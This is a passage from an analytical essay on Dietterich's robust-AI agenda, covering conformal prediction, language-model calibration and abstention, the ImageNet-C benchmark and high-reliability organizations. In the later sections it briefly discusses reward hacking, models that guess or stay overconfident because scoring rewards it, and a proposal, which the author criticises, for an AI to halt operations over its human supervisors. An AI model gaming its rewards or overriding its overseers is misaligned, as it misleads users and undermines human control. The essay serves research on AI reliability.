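If 90 percent of trips are easy and always end within the interval, and the other 10 percent are hard and never do, coverage is exactly 90 percent even though the interval is wrong for every hard trip.

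Dietterich and Hostetler looked for such clusters by counting how often runs from each starting state went outside limits meant to hold 90 percent of the time. In the tamarisk problem, only two of 32 starting states had significantly more failures than the expected 10 percent, about as many as chance would produce. In StarCraft, failures clustered where Blue had a large advantage. When Blue outnumbered Red by ten or more, 13 of 21 starting states had significantly more failures than expected. With 20 Blue units against 7 Red ones, 38 percent of runs went outside the limits, compared with 2 percent when each side had five units.

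Engineers who find a cluster can calibrate that region separately if they have enough runs from it, but they cannot keep dividing until every state has its own guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues showed in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that no method can generally give a useful guarantee for each individual case without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, the exact case at hand has almost certainly never occurred before, and past data cannot rule out that its outcomes are quite unlike those of similar cases.

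A weaker aim is to guarantee 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 5 percent of cases. Barber's lecture slides show that a simple way to do this is to require $1 - 0.1 \times 0.05 = 99.5$ percent coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most a tenth of it. But an interval with 99.5 percent coverage is usually very wide. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes localized methods, which give approximate coverage for cases drawn from a small neighbourhood of inputs.

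### When conditions change

The coverage guarantee fails under distribution shift. If prediction errors follow a bell curve and bad weather doubles their spread, an interval calibrated to cover 90 percent of outcomes covers only 59 percent. The system still reports 90 percent confidence, which is the worst part of this failure for safety.

Statisticians can correct exactly for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues, gives more weight to calibration cases that are more common in the new conditions. Suppose 1 percent of the robot's past trips were in rain, but half of its new ones will be. Each rainy trip gets a weight of $0.5/0.01 = 50$, and each dry one gets $0.5/0.99 \approx 0.5$.

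The repair depends on how much relevant data there is. If the 99 calibration trips include one rainy trip, and today's trip is also rainy, the total weight is about $50 + 49 + 50 = 149$, and today's trip accounts for a third of it. Its error is still unknown, so the method has to allow for it being arbitrarily large. Because a third is more than the permitted 10 percent, the interval becomes infinite. In effect the system abstains, which is sensible when it has data from only one rainy trip.

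*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 such methods on seven engineering datasets. The target was 95 percent coverage, meaning that the intervals should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. When the test data resembled the training data, every conformal method achieved at least 94.6 percent coverage on every dataset. The paper also tested conditions outside the training data, such as concrete older than any specimen in it and a new kind of fault in jet engines. Under these conditions, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always give an interval, and none was systematically better than the others.

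The twelfth method, which used weights, abstained on 85 percent of these points. Its coverage on the points it did answer was mostly close to the target, but on the concrete data it covered only 67 percent of the few it answered. Using the exact weights did not reduce its abstentions, because there were too few relevant calibration cases.

One of their explanations applies to the tamarisk and StarCraft work. Methods that use decision trees stop adapting beyond the range of the training data, because every input past the last dividing line gets the same answer. Dietterich and Hostetler's quantile regression uses decision trees, so it would give a battle with 40 Blue units much the same interval as one with 20, the largest number in their data.

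Other methods relax the assumption in different ways:

- Fixed weights can favour recent or similar cases when nobody knows what the shift is. *JAWS* (2022) explains that this leaves a coverage gap, which has a known bound but is generally not zero.
- Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès adjust the target as results come in, as *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) mentions. For example, a system could lower its permitted error rate by 0.9 points after each miss and raise it by 0.1 after each success, so that the changes balance when one interval in ten misses.
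- *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses weights for cases where the new inputs depend on the data already collected, as when a system uses its results to choose what to try next.
- *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses runs of one policy to judge another, which matters because Dietterich and Hostetler's intervals apply only to the policy that produced the runs.
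- Dai, Wu and Politis (2026), in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, derive intervals from one long sequence instead of many separate runs, provided that its statistical behaviour stays the same throughout.

Adjusting the target comes closest to handling an unforeseen change, because it doesn't need a description of the change. But it learns from misses, so it suits a daily forecast of electricity demand much better than a robot whose first miss could injure someone.

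### DARPA's competence programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the work on trajectories. In January 2019, DARPA (2019) announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme, saying that autonomous systems could not tell their human partners when a change in weather or lighting had affected their performance. On its *CAML* page, DARPA adds that learning systems could not report how complete their training was for a task, or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, the plan was three years of research and a year of demonstrations.

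In one project, BAE Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed software called MindfuL. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* reports BAE's claim that the first release could detect when a system entered an environment it had not trained for. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* describes the University of Texas's work on robots that model the competence of their own perception. Dietterich and Hostetler acknowledge a DARPA contract, and the file name of their slides contains the programme's initials.

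Their results are more informative than BAE's claim because they include coverage counts and an analysis of the failures. But they address an easier problem than the one in DARPA's announcement. The intervals hold only when conditions match the calibration runs, so they are not guaranteed to hold after a distribution shift such as a change in weather or lighting. BAE's detector is meant to detect such changes, but that is anomaly detection again, and it gives an operator no estimate of how well the system will perform in the new environment.

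### Whether language models know what they know

Developers can ask a language model directly for the probability that it will succeed at a task. Besides calibration, useful estimates need discrimination, which means higher probabilities for the tasks the model will succeed on. A model that succeeds on half its tasks and always answers "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone choose among the tasks. A model that gives 95 percent to tasks it completes 70 percent of the time, and 85 percent to tasks it completes 30 percent of the time, is badly overconfident, but its estimates are much more useful. Its developers can use past results to correct these estimates, as Guyer and Dietterich did.

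Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported early, fairly hopeful results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. On open questions, a model could propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, and these estimates improved when the model was first shown several of its own attempts. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability carried over partly to new kinds of question, but the estimates were less well calibrated there, just as conformal intervals are less reliable when conditions change.

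In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that developers reward language models for guessing when uncertain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure, and developers who use such scores to train and choose models end up with models that guess.

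OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent the penalty is 3, and a model whose chance of being right is $p$ expects to score

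$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. Under that rule, o4-mini's answers would score −201 per 100 questions and the newer model's −56, although neither model had been told of a penalty.

This is a convincing explanation of why models guess, but better scoring helps only if the model can estimate $p$. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on questions they should decline to answer, including some with false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually improves the answers.

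Forecasts of success on whole tasks are closer to what Dietterich wanted, because they come before the system acts. Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut studied them in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). Every model they tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would succeed at. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models showed some improvement. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along, even though the work so far should have given them more evidence of how they were doing.

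When a model can decline work, overconfidence can lead it to accept tasks it should refuse. Suppose a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 2, so a task is worth accepting only if the chance of success is above two thirds. A model that puts its chance at 90 percent would predict an average gain of 0.7 points per task. If its true success rate is 50 percent, it loses an average of 0.5 points. Barkan and colleagues found that some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions after the prompt showed them their own earlier failures, but others did not.

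## How the address shaped later research and Dietterich's own views

Dietterich's own work after the address included competence models. The effect on other researchers is harder to establish, because many people were already working on unreliable AI systems in 2016 and would have carried on without it. The best evidence would be papers that cite the address for one of its ideas. Papers by Dietterich and his collaborators, or under the same grant, show a connection but not which work influenced which. A shared subject alone does not show a connection.

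The works closest to the address rarely cite it for its ideas. The clearest citation is Dietterich's own, in his 2024 talk, which he presented as a progress report on the eight years since the address. But citations can understate influence. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) recommends anomaly detection, ensembles and caution about bad outcomes, which all come from the address's list of eight ideas, but it does not cite the address.

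### A grant that came before the address

The address is better described as a product of the $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute than as its cause. The grant came first, in 2015 according to its number, and Kumar lists the Phoenix lecture among its presentations, along with talks of the same title in Shenzhen and Nanjing that May. The project summary already contains the address's account of the history of AI as a move from known unknowns to unknown unknowns.

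The plan had two parts. The first was a form of conformal prediction that used anomaly scores so that a classifier could reject novel items. The second was reinforcement learning that rules out unsafe actions before looking for the most rewarding one. Such a system would choose a safe action that gains 7 over one that gains 10 on average but might be unsafe. Both parts relied on the principle that a system should monitor more variables than its task requires. For example, a cleaning robot that records only the dirt it removes cannot detect that it has knocked over a lamp.

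By September 2016 the team had published one paper, a theory of why anomaly detectors learn from so few examples. It had also improved the isolation forest by randomly rotating the data before growing each tree, which helps when measurements are strongly correlated. Kumar's list of progress includes no reinforcement learning results. Even after the team published its method for setting a detector's threshold, in 2018, Dietterich described the reinforcement learning half as the next stage. He wanted an agent to look ahead with a learned model and ask for help if it predicted a state that the detector rated as novel.

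### A benchmark of damaged photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) also acknowledges a grant from the institute and does not cite the address. It introduced ImageNet-C, a test made by damaging ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects such as pixelation. Each kind of damage has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions.

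The address had connected its first four ideas through an adversary who looks for the worst case. ImageNet-C measures an average instead. If $C$ is the set of corruptions, a classifier $f$ has a corruption robustness of

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big],$$

the probability of a right answer on a photograph with a randomly chosen kind of damage. Fog does not choose the pixels that would confuse a network most, so an average is the more natural measure for it.

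Some corruptions hide the object more than others. To stop the hardest ones from dominating the average, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error is the average of this figure over the 15 corruptions. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean photographs, so it compares how much accuracy the networks lose.

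Suppose that AlexNet gets 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of photographs wrong at the five levels of fog, and a newer network gets 30, 40, 55, 70 and 85 percent wrong. The totals are 350 and 280, so the newer network has a corruption error of 80 percent. Suppose also that AlexNet gets 40 percent of the clean photographs wrong and the newer network gets 20 percent wrong. Across the five levels, fog then adds 150 percentage points to AlexNet's errors and 180 to the newer network's, so the relative corruption error is 120 percent. The newer network makes fewer errors in fog only because it makes fewer on clean photographs.

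The first results showed this pattern (all figures in percent):

| Network | Error on clean photographs | Mean corruption error | Relative mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made just over half as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs but lost slightly more accuracy when the photographs were damaged, so robustness itself had barely changed in the years between the two. The DenseNets and ResNeXts were more robust, and in both families the larger network lost less accuracy than the smaller one. DenseNet-121 did worse than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but better on damaged ones.

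A companion test, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. When the object's size changed gradually, a small ResNet switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6 percent of the time, or nearly five times in 30 steps. Adversarial logit pairing, a method of training models to resist deliberate attacks, reduced this kind of instability by about 40 percent on a version of the test with smaller images. Other researchers had already broken the method as a defence, so such training can be useful even when it fails to stop attacks.

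A good score on ImageNet-C is weaker evidence than it was in 2019 that a network can handle unfamiliar kinds of image damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the benchmark to test this, so they discouraged training on the same corruptions. But foundation models have usually been trained on images with much of this damage. A current model's score still usefully measures how well it handles these 15 kinds of damage, but it is little guide to how the model would handle another kind. Li and colleagues created their rarer distortions for that reason.

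The test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who object that the tested model has no prior knowledge of a corruption, even if it encounters the same one many times. A car driving in fog receives thousands of foggy frames in a row and could adjust to them, much as the address suggested a system might after detecting a change in its inputs.

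### Agendas that share the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published four months after the Phoenix lecture, set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Three concern objectives: avoiding side effects, avoiding reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer did not intend), and supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. The other two are safe exploration and distributional shift. Only distributional shift is directly Dietterich's subject. The three problems about objectives concern misspecified goals, a threat he set aside.

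*Concrete Problems* and Dietterich's address are best treated as parallel responses to the same advances, since the dates suggest that neither had much influence on the other. *Concrete Problems* appeared more than a year before the printed address, so it could have drawn only on the lecture. Dietterich had time to cite it in the printed version but did not, though he did cite other work by Jacob Steinhardt, one of its co-authors.

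*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the address. It calls for systems that withstand unknown unknowns, anomaly detectors that warn human operators, and models that can assess the limits of their own competence. Its discussion of robustness opens with the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Automated trading was also one of Dietterich's five worrying cases.

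Hendrycks had been Dietterich's co-author, and the paper thanks Dietterich for feedback, so it is hardly independent of him. But Hendrycks and colleagues list *Concrete Problems* and four others as the earlier agendas they built on, not the address. Of Dietterich's work, they cite the corruption benchmark, the paper on outlier exposure and the 2018 note on organizations. He clearly influenced the paper, and his influence seems to have come through his later work and conversation.

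DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) resembles the address mainly in subject. It funded research on systems that can cope with situations outside their training. This is very nearly the problem Dietterich raised, but many researchers were working on it by then. Dietterich thanked DARPA in his 2021 talk without naming a programme, so his thanks do not show whether he influenced SAIL-ON.

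Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, gave *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) the subtitle "Four Steps Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence". Minsky's famous title could account for its resemblance to Dietterich's. Marcus objects to the field's reliance on ever larger training sets and more computing, and proposes hybrid systems that reason with explicit knowledge. His proposal has something in common with Dietterich's eighth idea, expanding the model. But Dietterich came to admire what large training sets had done for learned features, so their views on how to make AI robust diverged despite the similar titles.

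### The organization around the system

In 2016 Dietterich had named operators' errors as a threat and then put them aside. His 2018 note starts from them. Every AI system works inside a human organization, he argues, so what has to be safe is the combination. He begins with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that catastrophes are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts responded by studying nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that seldom had serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations, and the research identified five traits:

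- Preoccupation with failure. Staff assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has seen yet. They study near misses, and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify interpretations. The organization employs people with different backgrounds, so that somebody will question the obvious explanation of an event.
- Sensitivity to operations. A small group always knows the current state of the system and checks whether its known inputs explain its behaviour.
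- Commitment to resilience. Teams practise dealing with surprises, by combining familiar procedures in new ways.
- Flexible authority. Decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, whatever their rank, and anyone can stop operations.

Dietterich concludes that designers should build these traits into the human and the machine together, that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable, and that an AI system should monitor the people it works with for signs of trouble.

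Dietterich illustrates the second lesson with face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events, where it led them to 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. That is about 179 alerts per event, of which about 16 were correct. A team with time to check each alert could manage that many errors. Dietterich opposes putting the same technology in American police officers' body cameras because an officer facing someone who may be armed could not catch the errors in time, even if the error rate were the same.

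The third lesson is much less convincing. Dietterich wants the system to look for overconfidence, complacency and hubris in the team, and to have the power to halt operations when it finds them. Nobody has a dependable measure of hubris, and a mistaken halt during a landing or an operation could cause an accident. The proposal also gives a machine authority over the people meant to supervise it, which is risky if its goals are misspecified.

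### The grades of 2021

In his 2021 talk, Dietterich turned the traits into four tasks and graded the state of the art on each:

| Task | AI on its own | Humans and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the current situation | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining them | D | D |
| Improvising a solution | F | D |

The A is for well-established methods of tracking a changing system from its sensors. The program keeps a probability for each possible state $s_t$ and updates it after each observation $o_t$:

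$$P(s_t \mid o_t) \propto P(o_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_t).$$

The same model yields an anomaly score. After an action $a_t$, it predicts the next observation, and the score is

$$-\log P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t).$$

With natural logarithms, a reading scores 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 2, and 6.9 if the model gave it 1 in 1,000.

Dietterich gives human-AI teams a C for the first task because people and machines often fail to share what they know. His example is Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo. In his account, the autopilot had been compensating for ice on the aircraft without alerting the pilots. When it could no longer compensate, it handed control to the pilots, who did not understand the state of the plane.

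Explanation gets a D because existing methods offer only statistical explanations. A bank's program can flag a purchase as unusually large for a customer, but it does not infer that the customer has just bought a house and needs furniture. Improvisation gets an F, the lowest grade and the only one that improves when people work with the program. People can consider options outside the program's model, while the program checks their plan against the limits in that model.

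I would lower the first two grades. A program that tracks probabilities can be certain about the situation and still be wrong if its list of possible states omits the true one, which was the main point of the address. The B covers both anomaly detection, where Dietterich later judged the results with deep learning poor, and near misses, on which he called for more research in his slides. The D and the F are more informative because they identify work that the eight ideas barely addressed. An anomaly detector can stop a car, but the address offered little help with what to do next.

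### What counts as a near miss

High-reliability organizations learn from near misses, so an AI system that copied them would have to recognize near misses. A car can easily detect that it has passed within its two-metre safety margin of a pedestrian. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich described a harder case, in which the pedestrian jumps clear. If she jumps from half a metre away to 2.5 metres away, the car records a safe encounter because she was outside the margin when it passed.

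His earlier slides contain a definition that covers this case. Let $U(s_t)$ be the utility of the state that actually came about. Change the state or an action a few steps earlier, and let $s'_t$ be the state that would have followed. The event was a near miss if

$$U(s'_t) \ll U(s_t),$$

that is, if the altered history would have ended much worse. Working out $s'_t$ takes a causal model.

The definition of a near miss needs a limit on how much of the history one may alter. Any car that passes a pedestrian at two metres would have hit her if she had stepped into the road, so a system that counted every such case would report near misses on every street. Robust optimization had the same problem with an unlimited adversary, and a budget on the changes would help here too. For example, the system could count only altered histories that were reasonably likely. The jump would still count as a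 near miss, because the pedestrian might plausibly not have looked up, and then she would have stayed where she was.

### Robust yet fragile

Dietterich's other concern in 2024 was designs that are "robust yet fragile", an idea he takes from Carlson and Doyle. Engineers list the hazards they know, leave a margin of safety around each, and then optimize the design for cost or weight. The optimization removes any slack that the listed hazards do not require. Suppose the truck planner accounts for heavy crates, and tall stacks are quicker to load. It will stack the crates as high as its constraints permit, and if nobody listed crosswinds as a hazard, a strong one may tip the truck over.

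This goes further than the address's criticism of optimization, which concerned errors in what the model includes, such as a crate's weight. Here, even if the model is right about everything it includes, optimization uses up the spare capacity that might have absorbed a hazard the model leaves out.

Dietterich draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that systems tend to drift towards the limits of safe operation as an organization's budget shrinks and its staff leave. At present, only people notice and correct this drift.

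His remedy is to keep the design process ready to restart. A finished design reflects one set of choices among many, and a surprise may require engineers to revisit them. When Onewheels appear on the streets, a car company has to collect pictures of them and retrain its vision system, which is one of the easier repairs. If riders also move too fast for the car's existing safety margins, engineers have to define a new hazard, retrain the controller and perhaps add a sensor. A company that keeps its data, simulators, tests and experienced staff after launch can start this work at once instead of having to rebuild them while its cars are on the road.

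AI developers now face similar decisions about their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, then restored limited access while monitoring the model's actions. A high-reliability organization would also stop after a warning and resume under closer watch. But this is ordinary practice in aviation and nuclear power too, so the resemblance is not evidence that OpenAI drew on Dietterich's work.

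### Which ideas he kept

When Dietterich summarized the address at the start of the 2024 talk, he named three of its eight ideas: robust optimization, risk-sensitive objectives and anomaly detection. Three of the other five appear later in the talk in different forms. Foundation models are a way of expanding the model, and he hoped that researchers would one day be able to prove that the relationships a network has learned are causal. He also wanted proof that a learned function is smooth, meaning that its output cannot jump when its input changes slightly, which is close to the purpose of regularization. The remaining two, robust inference and portfolios, do not reappear, although he had recommended ensembles as recently as 2018.

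He also broadened his claim for robust optimization. The address presented it as a defence against known unknowns, but the 2024 summary offers it for "known and unknown model failures". That seems too broad, given his warning in the same talk about designs that withstand only the hazards their engineers listed.
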